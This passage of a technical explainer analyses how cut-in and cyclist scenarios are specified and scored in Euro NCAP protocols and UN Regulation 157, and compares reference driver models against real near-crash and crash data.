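|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 3.2 s | The other car ends up behind |
| 0.7 m/s | 2.3 s | The cars collide side to side |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.1 s | The other car enters the path 8 m ahead, and the faster car hits it from behind |

A test that fixes the speeds and the gap but not the sideways speed could therefore produce any of these outcomes.

Sideways speed also varies between drivers and systems. In road tests reported in *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025), the most assertive driver-assistance system took about 5 s to change lanes, and the others took around 7 s or more. Four of the five cars moved sideways more slowly than a human driver.

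### Euro NCAP's two car cases

Euro NCAP's July 2026 protocol contains two cut-ins by a car. In both, the target moves 3.5 m sideways at constant forward speed and finishes in the middle of the lane. Euro NCAP specifies the time to collision (TTC) at that moment:

| | Low-speed case | High-speed case |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the vehicle under test | 50 km/h | 120 km/h |
| Speed of the target | 10 km/h | 70 km/h |
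| Closing speed | 11.1 m/s | 13.9 m/s |
| TTC when the lane change is complete | 0 s | 1.5 s |
| Length of the lane change | 14.5 m | 60 m |
| Duration of the lane change | 5.2 s | 3.1 s |

The two car cut-ins are together worth one of the 15 points for adaptive cruise control (ACC). Cut-ins by a motorcycle, which ends up off-centre in the lane, are worth another half point. The whole vehicle-assistance assessment is worth 40 points, so a car that fails both car cut-ins loses 2.5% of the total.

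Laboratories run both cases on every car, whereas for most other ACC tests they check a selection of speeds against the manufacturer's predictions. They set the ACC to its shortest following distance. The 5 m/s² limit on ACC braking has a tolerance of 10%.

In the high-speed case, the gap at the end of the lane change is 13.9 × 1.5 = 20.8 m. The steady braking needed to match the target's speed just before contact is:

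braking needed = closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap) = closing speed ÷ (2 × TTC)

This gives 13.9 ÷ 3 = 4.6 m/s², which is within the limit for ACC, but only if the car begins braking at once. The longest delay it can afford is:

longest delay = TTC − closing speed ÷ (2 × braking limit)

With deceleration limited to 5 m/s², the car can wait at most 1.5 − 1.39 = 0.11 s before braking. Using the full tolerance, 5.5 m/s², increases this delay to 0.24 s. Brakes also take time to build up force. If deceleration rises evenly to its maximum over half a second, the car loses about as much distance as it would by waiting a quarter of a second, which is longer than either delay. A car that starts braking only when the target is centred in the lane will therefore almost certainly fail to avoid it with ACC alone.

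If the car starts braking earlier, the task is much easier. The next table shows how much braking is needed at each stage, assuming a target 1.7 m wide that starts in the middle of its lane and follows the curves in the protocol:

| Stage of the lane change | Low-speed case: TTC | Low-speed case: braking needed | High-speed case: TTC | High-speed case: braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways movement starts | 5.2 s | 1.1 m/s² | 4.6 s | 1.5 m/s² |
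| Target's side reaches the lane marking | 3.4 s | 1.7 m/s² | 3.5 s | 2.0 m/s² |
| Target's centre reaches the lane marking | 2.6 s | 2.1 m/s² | 3.0 s | 2.3 m/s² |
| Lane change complete | 0 s | Too late | 1.5 s | 4.6 m/s² |

To pass the low-speed case, a car must react during the lane change. A time to collision (TTC) of 0 s means that a car that has not braked reaches the target just as the target settles in the middle of the lane. ACC braking at 5 m/s² has to start at least 1.1 s earlier, when the target's centre is still about 0.3 m from the middle.

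The cut-in cases with TTCs of 0 s and 1.5 s allow almost the same time to react, although the first looks far more severe. From the moment the target's side reaches the lane marking, the car has about 2.2 s in the low-speed case and about 2.1 s in the high-speed case before braking at 5 m/s² can no longer avoid a collision. The published TTCs differ mainly because the slower target takes two seconds longer to change lane.

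Both cases are much more severe than most cut-ins on the road. The 20.8 m gap in the high-speed case is nearly three times the median that Alhuraish and colleagues measured ahead of Waymo's cars, but it closes at 50 km/h, whereas in a typical cut-in the gap does not close at all. A pass or fail therefore does not indicate how smoothly a car handles everyday cut-ins.

### The UN rule for automated lane keeping

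Regulation 157 applies to automated driving systems (ADS) that keep a car in its lane on motorways at up to 130 km/h. The system must avoid a collision with a slower vehicle that cuts in and keeps its speed, provided that the time to collision (TTC) is longer than:

TTC = closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The first term is the TTC at which steady braking of 6 m/s² only just prevents an impact. The remaining 0.35 s allows for the delay before the car brakes. Regulators measure the TTC when the outside of the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 m beyond the lane marking. The vehicle's sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 s before that point.

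A vehicle that starts in the middle of its lane has to move about 1.2 m sideways to reach the measuring point. To do this in less than 0.72 s, it would need to average about 1.7 m/s. The visibility condition therefore exempts the system mainly when the other vehicle was hidden or moved over exceptionally fast.

For a closing speed of 50 km/h, the formula gives 13.9 ÷ 12 + 0.35 = 1.5 s. Euro NCAP's high-speed case has the same closing speed and also uses a TTC of 1.5 s, but measures it later, when the target is centred in the lane. The target reaches the UN measuring point about 1.8 s before that, when the TTC is about 3.3 s. A system meeting the UN requirement must therefore cope with a cut-in that leaves less than half as much time.

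If a laboratory moved Euro NCAP's target closer, so that the TTC was 1.5 s at the UN measuring point, a car that did not brake would hit the target about 0.3 s before the lane change was complete. ACC limited to 5 m/s² would again have only 0.11 s to spare after the measuring point, whereas the UN formula assumes braking of 6 m/s². The stricter timing is reasonable for the UN system because nobody is watching the road when it is active.

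The European Commission's limit for fully automated vehicles is slightly stricter than the UN's. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, the UN formula gives 1.04 s and the Commission's gives 0.94 s. Both assume braking of 6 m/s², but the Commission's allows a delay of 0.25 s instead of 0.35 s.

The formula assumes that the vehicle cutting in keeps its speed, so it does not cover a driver who moves over and then brakes. Regulation 157 still prohibits collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and it includes simulated drivers as guidance on which collisions a competent and careful person could have prevented.

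### Recorded and simplified cut-ins

Describing a cut-in with a few constant values lets testers vary those values and run thousands of tests, but it also removes details that can determine whether a car crashes. De Gelder and Op den Camp measured this effect by simulating recorded cut-ins and simplified versions of them, then checking whether the results agreed.

They used the 362 cut-ins from highD described above. None had led to a collision or near-collision, so they simulated each one from ten starting distances, equivalent to 2 s down to 0.2 s of driving time for the car behind. This made 3,620 cut-ins. One of four simulated drivers took the place of the person who had been driving the car behind, and the researchers judged each run by three criteria:

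- The cars do not collide.
- The time to collision (TTC) stays above 1 s.
- The Brake Threat Number, which compares the braking needed with the most the car can achieve, stays below 0.8. Above 1, braking cannot prevent a collision.

The failure rate depended heavily on the criterion. One simulated driver followed the UN rule, braking at 6 m/s² starting 0.35 s after the TTC fell below the threshold. With the recorded movements, it collided in 349 runs (10%), but it failed the TTC criterion in 2,249 (62%) and the braking criterion in 2,481 (69%). A driver who waits until the last moment often avoids the crash only narrowly, so a system that did no more than follow the rule would produce many close calls.

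The researchers then repeated the runs with seven simplified versions of the other car's movement:

| Version | How the other car moves | Agreement with the recorded cut-ins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constant forward and sideways speed, similar to Regulation 157 | The starting point for comparison |
| 2 | As version 1, with constant acceleration or braking | Better |
| 3 and 4 | As versions 1 and 2, but the lane change is instantaneous | Usually much worse |
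| 5, 6 and 7 | A statistical summary of the recorded movement, using three, four or five values | Generally best with four or five values |

They measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of failures in the recorded cut-ins that also appear in the simplified ones. Precision is the share of failures in the simplified cut-ins that also appear in the recorded ones.

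F1 = 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision)

Suppose 100 recorded cut-ins end in failure. The simplified versions reproduce 80 of these failures and add 40 that did not happen with the recorded movement. Recall is 80%, precision is 67%, and the F1 score is 0.73 out of a possible 1.

Making the lane change instantaneous mostly reduced precision. The simulated driver had less time to react, so many cut-ins that were harmless in the recording became failures. This is the less serious error for a safety test, and de Gelder and Op den Camp note that recall alone might be enough for safety purposes. However, a manufacturer might have to make a safe system more cautious than necessary.

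The best simplification also depended on the simulated driver. For the driver that followed the UN rule, the versions with acceleration matched best on the TTC and braking criteria, even when the lane change was instantaneous. This driver reacts only when the TTC crosses a threshold, so a small change in the other car's speed can alter when it brakes. A regulator therefore cannot assume that one simplified cut-in suits every system.

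Drivers change speed when they cut in, but usually not by much. In highD, Lu and colleagues found that drivers who moved over within 30 m changed speed by a total of about 1 m/s on average, from four seconds before the sideways movement began to one second after, compared with about 0.8 m/s for other lane changes. In the two seconds after crossing the lane marking, drivers who had cut in within 10 m accelerated 33% of the time, compared with 49% for other lane changes.

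Averages like these can hide dangerous cases. Alhuraish and colleagues describe a car that was moving faster than the Waymo car when it began to cut in 12 m ahead. It started braking as it entered the lane, and by the time it had merged, the gap was 5 m and the TTC was 1.1 s. A test that kept both cars at their speeds from the start of the manoeuvre would have shown no danger, because the gap would have kept growing.

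Euro NCAP's high-speed case would also be much harder if the target braked. If the target slowed at only 1 m/s² once it was in the lane, the vehicle under test would need to brake at 5.6 m/s² instead of 4.6 m/s². The higher rate exceeds the ACC limit even with the tolerance.

De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that future amendments to Regulation 157 require a justification for how a scenario is simplified. They also suggest simulating some recorded cut-ins alongside the simplified ones to check that the simplification still works. Each value added to a scenario's description makes it harder to estimate how common a combination is and to cover all the combinations in tests, so adding more values is not always better.

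Their experiment supports this recommendation but does not show how large the effect would be for a real system, because the simulated drivers are much simpler than a production car. Moving the vehicles closer together also created situations that never happened, and a driver with only 0.2 s of space behind might have changed lane differently or not at all.

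## Which cut-ins a careful driver could avoid

Some cut-ins end in a collision whatever the driver behind does. *Assessing the crash avoidance potential of cut-in crashes* (Solin, 2025) simulated 35 real crashes, in most of which the other car never got in front. An idealised car that braked at 9.8 m/s² from the first moment of the lane change still collided in nine of the 35. A regulator therefore cannot require an automated driving system (ADS) to avoid every cut-in collision, and has to decide which ones to excuse.

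For cut-ins outside its avoidance formula, the 2021 text of UN Regulation 157 on Lexploria requires the system to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". Annex 3 of the amended regulation specifies two simulated drivers, known as reference driver models, to represent this standard. If the simulated driver avoids a collision, the collision counts as preventable and the system must avoid it too. Otherwise, the system only has to reduce the severity.

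### The Competent and Careful model

Researchers call one of them the Competent and Careful model, after the wording of the regulation. It brakes in an emergency or not at all. Kristiansson (2022), in *Method development for evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, and Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, describe the steps in a cut-in:

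1. The other car can wander up to 0.375 m to either side of the middle of its lane without any response.
2. Once it goes further, the simulated driver takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking.
3. The braking rises over 0.6 s to 7.6 m/s² and stays there.

The two descriptions differ on how the simulated driver uses a time to collision (TTC) of 2 s. According to Olleja and colleagues, the driver brakes only if the TTC is below 2 s. According to Kristiansson, a TTC of 2 s triggers a separate emergency stage, in which the driver brakes at up to 8.3 m/s² once the other car is partly in the way.

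The regulation gives no reasons for these values. In the doctoral thesis *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, Olleja (2026) writes that they appear to come from a small group of people in a Japanese driving simulator, with no direct link to how competent or careful those people were. The braking is also stronger than most people manage. The thesis cites research in which ordinary drivers braked at about 5 m/s² on average in an emergency.

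### The Fuzzy Safety Model

The other simulated driver, the Fuzzy Safety Model, comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, argue that a model that either brakes fully or not at all leaves out what defensive drivers do. These drivers slow down gently when they see a risk developing, which keeps them out of many emergencies.

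The model starts with a sideways check. It considers braking only if the other car is ahead, slower, moving towards the lane, and due to enter the path before the faster car has completely passed it. The strength of the braking then depends on two values between 0 and 1:

- The proactive value shows whether the driver is too close to cope if the car ahead suddenly brakes at 7 m/s².
- The critical value shows whether the driver is about to hit the car ahead even if that car keeps its speed.

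Each value is 0 if a driver who takes 0.75 s to react could avoid the collision by braking at 4 m/s². It is 1 if even 6 m/s² would not be enough, and it changes evenly in between. When the critical value is 0:

braking = 4 m/s² × proactive value

When the critical value is above 0:

braking = 4 m/s² + 2 m/s² × critical value

The simulated driver therefore never brakes harder than 6 m/s². Braking starts 0.75 s after the checks detect a risk and builds up at the same rate as in the Competent and Careful model.

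### One cut-in through both models

Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h, and a car 23 m ahead in the next lane is travelling at 72 km/h. The slower car starts moving sideways towards the faster car's lane at a steady 1 m/s. Both cars are 5 m long and 2 m wide, and the lanes are 3.5 m wide, as in Kristiansson's simulations. The sides of the cars are therefore 1.5 m apart at the start, and the faster car gains on the slower one at 10 m/s.

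| | Competent and Careful model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Time when the danger registers | 0.38 s | 0 s |
| Time when braking starts | 1.53 s | 0.75 s |
| Gap when braking starts | 7.8 m | 15.5 m |
| Braking reached | 7.6 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Outcome | Hits the other car at a closing speed of 18 km/h | Matches its speed with 1.4 m to spare |

In the Competent and Careful model, the slower car takes 0.38 s to leave its 0.375 m zone, and a fixed delay of 1.15 s follows before braking starts. By then, the slower car is already in the way. Even with Kristiansson's emergency stage, the cars still collide at about 14 km/h.

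In the Fuzzy Safety Model, the sideways check detects a risk as soon as the slower car starts to move sideways. The proactive value is already 1 by then, because at these speeds it is 1 at any gap below about 70 m. The simulated driver brakes about half as hard but starts 0.78 s earlier, which leaves almost 8 m more room.

The regulation's models thus give different answers to whether a careful driver could have avoided this collision. At the same speeds, their answers differ for any starting gap between about 18 m and 24 m. In this example, the avoidance formula requires an ADS to avoid the collision, even though the Competent and Careful model does not avoid it, because the TTC at the formula's measuring point is 1.25 s, above the limit of 1.18 s. If the slower car also braked, the formula would no longer apply, and whether an ADS had to avoid the collision could depend on the choice of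 model.

Kristiansson compared the models in a much larger set of cut-ins, with the faster car at 60 km/h. Kristiansson combined 17 gaps, nine sideways speeds and 20 closing speeds into 3,060 cases, then removed those where the other car would have ended up behind. The Competent and Careful model crashed more than twice as often as the Fuzzy Safety Model. Many of its crashes happened at close to its original speed, so it had hardly begun to brake. Kristiansson's version built up its braking faster than the regulation specifies, which should have helped it. The ratio can't be applied to real traffic, however, because Kristiansson chose difficult cases without considering how often they occur.

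### Near-crashes that real drivers avoided

Neither comparison shows which model is closer to a good human driver. To find out, Olleja and colleagues used SHRP2, a US study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers in their own cars for up to three years. They started with 685 cut-in events, only three of which were crashes. Earlier researchers had reviewed 209 of the near-crashes and kept 51, leaving out cases that involved, for example, traffic jams, distracted drivers, or drivers who steered away instead of braking. Further exclusions, mainly for poor video, left 38.

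The researchers reconstructed the other car's path from the video frame by frame. They then removed the real driver's braking, so that the driver's car kept a constant speed, and let each model brake instead while the other car repeated its recorded movement. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a collision.

| | Real drivers | Competent and Careful model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|---|
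| Events with braking | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Braked later than the real driver | – | 27 of 34 | 10 of 38 |
| Median difference from the real driver | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked while the other car was still fully in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Collisions | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The simulated driver in the Competent and Careful model crashed in three of the 24 events where braking was needed. In all three, the other car moved sideways fairly fast. The model's delay is the same however quickly the other car moves. At 2 m/s, for example, a car that starts 1.5 m to the side is in the way after 0.75 s, but the simulated driver does not start braking until 1.34 s. The cars did not collide in the four events without any braking.

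The Fuzzy Safety Model avoided every collision, but often by braking long before the real driver did. In five events it braked more than 2 s earlier, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the model may be too careful. They point out that Mattas and colleagues also found it braking for cars that never left their lane in the highD recordings.

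The Competent and Careful model collided in three of the 24 near-crashes, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 31%. The selection of events also favours the human drivers, because a similar cut-in that ended in a crash would not be in the sample. The humans therefore had no collisions, and no model could have had fewer. The result shows that the model fails to avoid some collisions that people can avoid, but not that it crashes more often than they do overall.

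Two thirds of the drivers were under 35, compared with about a third of US licence holders, and younger drivers tend to spot hazards more slowly. But leaving out distracted drivers made the group more careful than average. The timing of their reactions is also somewhat uncertain, because a driver may have braked for something other than the car cutting in.

### Crashes that real drivers did not avoid

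In a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Solin studied the opposite outcome, using reconstructions of 48 cut-in crashes from a Volvo Cars database. Solin counted 13 as frontal, meaning the other car was completely ahead when it began to move over and the front of the following car hit it. The other 35 were non-frontal.

Solin replaced the driver of the following car with each reference model, and also with an ideal model designed to outperform any real car. The ideal model started braking when the lane change visibly began, a moment identified in hindsight. Solin tried three braking profiles, the strongest of which applied a deceleration of 9.8 m/s² immediately.

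| | Frontal crashes avoided | Non-frontal crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Competent and Careful model | 5 of 13 (38.5%) | 0 of 33 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 9 of 11 (81.8%) | 0 of 35 |
| Ideal model, strongest braking | 13 of 13 (100%) | 26 of 35 (74.3%) |

The totals vary because Solin left out cases where a model braked more than a second before the lane change began. Slowing slightly several seconds earlier can prevent a simulated crash by putting the car in a different place, which doesn't test how the model responds to the cut-in. This removed two frontal crashes for the Fuzzy Safety Model. Counting both as avoided would raise its share of crashes avoided to 85%, and counting both as failures would lower it to 69%, so it does better than the Competent and Careful model either way. The difference is uncertain because there were so few crashes. The 95% confidence intervals are 18–65% for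 the Competent and Careful model and 52–95% for the Fuzzy Safety Model. Solin gives the Fuzzy Safety Model's maximum braking as 0.6 m/s², almost certainly a misprint for 6 m/s², since such weak braking could hardly have prevented most of these crashes.

The ideal model avoided all 13 frontal crashes, so braking alone could in theory have prevented them. The Competent and Careful model failed to avoid eight, so an ADS could have crashed in those eight and still matched it. The ideal model overestimates what people can do, because it used hindsight and assumed perfect sensing, but eight of 13 is still a large share to treat as unpreventable.

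Neither reference model is useful for judging which non-frontal crashes a careful driver could avoid. Both respond only to vehicles ahead, so they avoided none of these crashes, while the ideal model avoided up to 26. An alert driver can sometimes see a car drifting over from alongside and brake or move away, so these crashes shouldn't be classed as unpreventable just because the reference models failed to avoid them.

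The Volvo sample has the opposite bias to the near-crashes because it contains only drivers who crashed, so no model could do worse than the humans. The Competent and Careful model prevented five collisions that real drivers had, but it also crashed in three cases where other drivers avoided a collision. A fair comparison would need both crashes and near-crashes, in the proportions in which they occur. Olleja and colleagues also recommend testing reference models on both.

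### Is a simple benchmark good enough?

Simple models are practical for a regulator because every value is public and anyone can work through a cut-in by hand, as above, so an authority and a manufacturer should reach the same verdict. A statistical model of thousands of drivers might be more realistic, but the two could then argue about whose driving it represented. An ADS also does not have to imitate the simulated driver. Olleja and colleagues accept that it might safely brake later than the model if, for example, it can also steer around the other car. The regulation uses the models only to decide which collisions are preventable, so they set a minimum standard and do not need to match any real driver.

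This defence works only if the minimum is high enough. In the SHRP2 events, the Competent and Careful model did worse than a group of mostly young volunteers with no special training. An ADS that matched the model could pass the assessment and still crash where ordinary drivers do not. The model's transparency does not correct this, but it did make the fault easier to find, because the model's description shows that its delay never changes.

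The opposite complaint is that the Fuzzy Safety Model could fail a safe ADS. Olleja and colleagues give the example of a car that drifts slightly towards the lane marking and a second or two later cuts in sharply. The model slows down in response to the drift and so avoids the collision, which the regulator then classes as preventable. A careful person might have ignored the drift and been unable to avoid the sharp cut-in.

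Mattas and colleagues proposed the Fuzzy Safety Model for the regulation to set a higher standard for the first automated vehicles. They found that anticipation greatly reduces the number of unpreventable scenarios, and that the model classified real traffic better than the three others they compared it with. Olleja and colleagues object that everyday traffic contains very few emergencies. Recordings of it can show how often a model brakes unnecessarily, but they give little evidence of which crashes a person could have prevented.

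A standard that is too lenient seems worse than one that is too strict. An ADS watches the road continuously, so it is reasonable to expect more of it than of a person, even if "competent and careful human" is then a misleading name for the standard. A standard that is too strict can cause unnecessary braking, which endangers the cars behind. The results of Solin and of Olleja and colleagues do not show this danger because neither study simulated following traffic.

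In the 2026 thesis, Olleja says the regulation is unclear about what using the models as "guidance" means, and warns that developers may treat outperforming a model as proof that their system is good enough. Where the two models disagree, developers could also cite the more lenient one.

### Recognising a lane change earlier

Olleja's thesis proposes changing the definition of when a lane change begins in a reference model. Under the new definition, a lane change begins when the vehicle's sideways speed reaches 0.15 m/s. If the vehicle moves over more slowly than that, the lane change begins when it is within 5 cm of the lane marking and still moving towards it. Olleja developed this definition with other researchers using recordings from a motorway around Gothenburg.

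The researchers tested sideways speed thresholds from 0.10 to 0.30 m/s on real lane changes. At 0.20 m/s and above, only the distance to the marking affected the result. A threshold of 0.15 m/s was the most accurate, although it produced some false alarms. In ordinary driving without lane changes, vehicles' sideways speed was at most 0.17 m/s 90% of the time, so the threshold falls within the range of normal lane keeping.

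The new definition would let the Competent and Careful model react earlier. If a car accelerates sideways at 1 m/s², it reaches 0.15 m/s after 0.15 s but takes 0.87 s to move 0.375 m, so the model would gain about 0.7 s. At 2 m/s², the gain is only about 0.5 s. Earlier detection therefore helps least in fast cut-ins, the kind in which the model crashed, and the fixed delay of 1.15 s would remain.

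Olleja therefore also wants reference models to account for surprise and urgency. Surprise occurs when events depart from what the driver expected, and urgency is how soon the driver must act. In the Competent and Careful model, surprise depends only on the other car's position in its lane, and urgency only on the TTC along the road. The Fuzzy Safety Model brakes harder when a situation is more urgent, but urgency does not affect when it starts braking. Adding the time left before the other car enters the driver's path to both models could make the Competent and Careful model respond sooner to a sharp cut-in and stop the Fuzzy Safety Model from braking for a distant one. A model from Waymo already measures surprise, but leaves out urgency and assumes that the driver is always looking at the danger, which real drivers are not.

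A more realistic model would still leave open how careful the simulated driver should be. Olleja discusses four possible foundations for a safety standard:

- **Measured behaviour:** how some chosen group of people drives. Recordings of ordinary traffic often show what was good enough at the time and not the best the drivers could do.
- **Society's expectations:** how people think drivers ought to behave. Driving instructors could demonstrate this, although Olleja knows of nobody who has built a standard that way.
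- **Comfort limits:** the closest distances or hardest braking that drivers accept without discomfort. Finding them requires dedicated experiments.
- **Objective safety:** rules that would prevent every crash if everyone followed them. On a narrow street with parked cars, they could require a car to crawl in case a child runs out.

One way to set a standard from measured behaviour is to choose a level that only the more careful drivers reach. Olleja and two colleagues suggested this in 2023 for cars overtaking cyclists, using the 80th percentile of measures such as the sideways distance to the cyclist. This is difficult when the standard combines several measures. If one driver in five reaches the required level on each of three unrelated measures, fewer than one in a hundred reaches all three, so almost nobody meets the standard. If the regulator instead sets each level so that half of drivers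 reach it, about one in eight reaches all three, but the standard is then only average on each measure.

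## Car-to-cyclist test cases

Collisions between cars and cyclists take more forms than cut-ins do. A cyclist may cross in front of a car, ride ahead of it, or hit a door that an occupant has just opened. *Car-to-Cyclist Crashes in Europe and Derivation of Use Cases* (Wisch, Lerner and colleagues, 2017) reports that 2,065 cyclists died on European Union roads in 2015, nearly half of them in crashes with a single car.

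An earlier European project, CATS, identified the main crash types for testing automatic emergency braking (AEB). It sorted crashes by the cyclist's direction and by what the car and the bicycle were doing, but left out the road layout and who had right of way. Wisch and colleagues added these details for PROSPECT, an EU-funded project to improve the systems that protect pedestrians and cyclists.

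### Ranking crashes by injuries and by deaths

Wisch and colleagues used the EU's CARE database and national police statistics from Germany, Sweden and Hungary. They also used in-depth data from the same countries: GIDAS, 311 Swedish crashes involving Volvo cars, and 100 crashes in and around Budapest. They sorted crashes into five types: a cyclist crossing from the near side (the side next to the kerb), a cyclist crossing from the far side, a turning car, a car and cyclist travelling along the same road, and all other crashes.

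The most common type depended on which injuries and which records they counted:

| Cyclists counted | Most common crash | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | Car and cyclist travelling along the same road | 25–64%, depending on the country |
| Killed or seriously injured | Car going straight, cyclist crossing from either side | 42–52%, depending on the country |
| At least moderately injured, Swedish Volvo data | Car turning | 37% |

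The researchers suggest that crashes with cyclists riding along the road kill more cyclists because cars hit them at higher speeds on rural roads. In German towns, crashes with cyclists crossing from the near side caused the most deaths. Cyclists aged 75 and over died in crashes with cars at four to five times the rate of people around 40.

The German police data covered 118 cyclists who died and 9,275 who were seriously injured. Deaths made up 1.3% of the combined group, so a ranking based on that group mostly reflects serious injuries, and a test programme that relies on it will favour crossings.

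The Swedish figures also differed by source. Crossings were the most common type of crash in police records, but in the Volvo data they came second, at 34%, behind crashes with turning cars. The researchers note that the two sources use slightly different injury thresholds, that police miss certain types of crash and use coarse categories, and that the Volvo data cover only one make of car.

### From crash types to use cases

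A crash type such as "cyclist crossing from the right" is too vague to design a system around. Wisch and colleagues therefore divided the crash types into use cases, which also describe the road, the right of way and what the driver intended to do. They started with 4,272 crashes in German towns, recorded in GIDAS between 2000 and 2013, and worked in five steps:

1. They dropped every crash type that made up less than 1% of the total, which left 3,497 crashes.
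2. They read these one by one to add the driver's task, the road layout and the right of way, and kept 3,171.
3. They grouped crashes that matched on right of way, cyclist's direction, driver's intention and road shape.
4. They weighted the groups to match German national statistics.
5. They ranked the groups by weighted frequency and by the cost of the injuries to society.

This produced 35 use cases, which covered 2,669 crashes, or 62% of those at the start. A separate ranking of the 515 crashes that killed or seriously injured a cyclist produced 29. The top five were the same in both:

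1. A driver turning right from a minor road fails to give way to a cyclist coming from the right on a pavement or cycle path.
2. A cyclist rides off the pavement or cycle path on the right, directly in front of a car going straight.
3. A cyclist coming from the right at a junction fails to give way to a car on the main road.
4. A cyclist passing a vehicle hits the driver's door as it opens.
5. A driver turning right from a minor road fails to give way to a cyclist coming from the left on a pavement or cycle path.

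The researchers started with crashes in towns, as the project required, which excluded the rural crashes that account for so many deaths. As one would expect from urban crashes, crossings dominate the list.

To turn a use case into a test, engineers also need speeds, a collision point and the position of anything that blocks the view. *Car crashes with two-wheelers in China* (Sui, 2020) compares how European projects chose these values. CATS and PROSPECT both took them from in-depth records of crashes that killed or seriously injured a cyclist.

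Some of the detail that the use cases add is lost on the test track. The second and third use cases differ in road layout and traffic rules, but in both a bicycle crosses from the near side in front of a car going straight, so they become the same test on an empty surface with no signs. Wisch and colleagues note that the AEB systems of the time considered only speeds and distances, although the driving context strongly affected how often crashes happened. A system that uses this context, for example by preparing to brake at a cycle path, would score no better on a test without it.

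### Euro NCAP's seven cyclist cases

Five of the current cases are in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026). The other two, in which the car is initially stationary, are in its *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions Protocol* (2026).

| Case | Car speed | Cyclist speed | What the car must do | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing from the near side | 10–60 km/h | 15 km/h | Brake | 1.25 |
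| Crossing from the far side | 10–60 km/h | 20 km/h | Brake | 1.25 |
| Crossing from behind parked cars on the near side | 10–60 km/h | 10 km/h | Brake | 2.5 |
| Riding ahead in the same direction | 20–60 km/h | 15 km/h | Brake | 2.5, shared with the next row |
| Riding ahead in the same direction | 50–80 km/h | 20 km/h | Warn the driver | – |
| Crossing while the car turns | 10–25 km/h | 15 km/h | Brake | 2.5 |
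| Crossing as the car moves off beside an obstruction | From standstill | 10–20 km/h | Brake | 3 |
| Passing a parked car as a door opens | Parked | 10–20 km/h | Inform, warn or hold the door shut | 2 |

The points include those for robustness layers and for conditions outside the standard range. The car can earn partial credit by slowing down before it hits the target in the three crossing cases where the car is moving, and when it brakes for a cyclist riding ahead. In the turning and moving-off cases, it earns credit only by avoiding contact.

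The near-side crossing corresponds to the second and third use cases. The far-side crossing represents a cyclist who has already crossed the opposite lane. The parked cars add the blocked view that Wisch and colleagues found in about half of the non-junction crashes where a cyclist suddenly rode out. In the turning case, the car turns across the path of a cyclist riding straight on, either in the car's original direction or towards it. The car turns across the oncoming lane at 10–25 km/h, but towards the near side only at 10 km/h.

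The case with a cyclist riding ahead represents the crash along the road. Above 60 km/h, a car can pass with only a warning if it sounds at least 1.7 s before impact. If the driver takes 1.2 s to react, the delay Euro NCAP uses when it tests warnings for stationary cars, only 0.5 s is left. At a car speed of 50 km/h, the closing speed is 8.3 m/s and the driver would have to brake at 8.3 m/s², which is just possible on a dry road. At 80 km/h, the driver would have to brake at 16.7 m/s², which is impossible. The driver would have to steer instead, but a car with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² moves only about 0.6 m in 0.5 s. That may be enough to miss a cyclist near the edge of the car's path, but not one in the middle. A car can therefore pass at 80 km/h with a warning that comes too late for many drivers.

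The four cases with a cyclist crossing a car's straight path are worth 8 of the 15 cyclist points, or 53%, and the scenario with a cyclist riding ahead of the car is worth 17%. This weighting is close to the ranking by killed or seriously injured cyclists, but far from the ranking by deaths. Points need not match crash shares exactly, since some crashes are easier to prevent than others, but a programme aimed mainly at reducing deaths would probably give more weight to cyclists on rural roads.

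### A cyclist behind parked cars

Euro NCAP leaves at most 0.3 m between the parked cars, presumably so that sensors cannot see the cyclist through the gap. How long the cyclist is visible depends on how close the parked cars are to the test car's path. For example, the parked cars might stand 1 m to the side of a test car 1.8 m wide, with the cyclist riding out immediately in front of them. If neither the test car nor the cyclist brakes, the middle of the car's front hits the bicycle at the pedals.

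The front wheel is about 1 m ahead of the pedals. When it comes into view, the pedals still have to travel that 1 m, the 1 m gap beside the car, and 0.9 m to the middle of the car. At 10 km/h, or 2.78 m/s, this gives:

time visible = 2.9 ÷ 2.78 = 1.04 s

A car that keeps its speed also reaches the collision point in 1.04 s. The highest speed from which it can stop in time is:

highest speed = 2 × braking × (time visible − delay)

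Euro NCAP requires a test track with enough grip for braking at about 8.8 m/s². If the system takes 0.25 s to recognise the cyclist and loses another 0.25 s while the brakes build up force, the total delay is 0.5 s and the highest speed is about 34 km/h.

| Car speed | Distance to the cyclist's line when the wheel appears | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 5.8 m | Stops with 1.3 m to spare |
| 30 km/h | 8.7 m | Stops with 0.6 m to spare |
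| 40 km/h | 11.6 m | Hits the cyclist at 15 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 14.5 m | Hits the cyclist at 28 km/h |
| 60 km/h | 17.4 m | Hits the cyclist at 39 km/h |

In the 60 km/h test, an impact above 30 km/h earns no credit. To stop from 60 km/h, the test car would need the cyclist to be in view for about 1.45 s, so the parked cars would have to be 2.1 m from the test car's side instead of 1 m.

Each tenth of a second of delay changes the highest speed by about 6 km/h. How much of the bicycle the system needs to see has an even larger effect. If it recognises the cyclist only once the pedals have cleared the parked car, the visible time falls to 0.68 s and the highest speed to about 12 km/h. Much of the difference between two cars in this test could therefore come from how early they recognise part of a bicycle.

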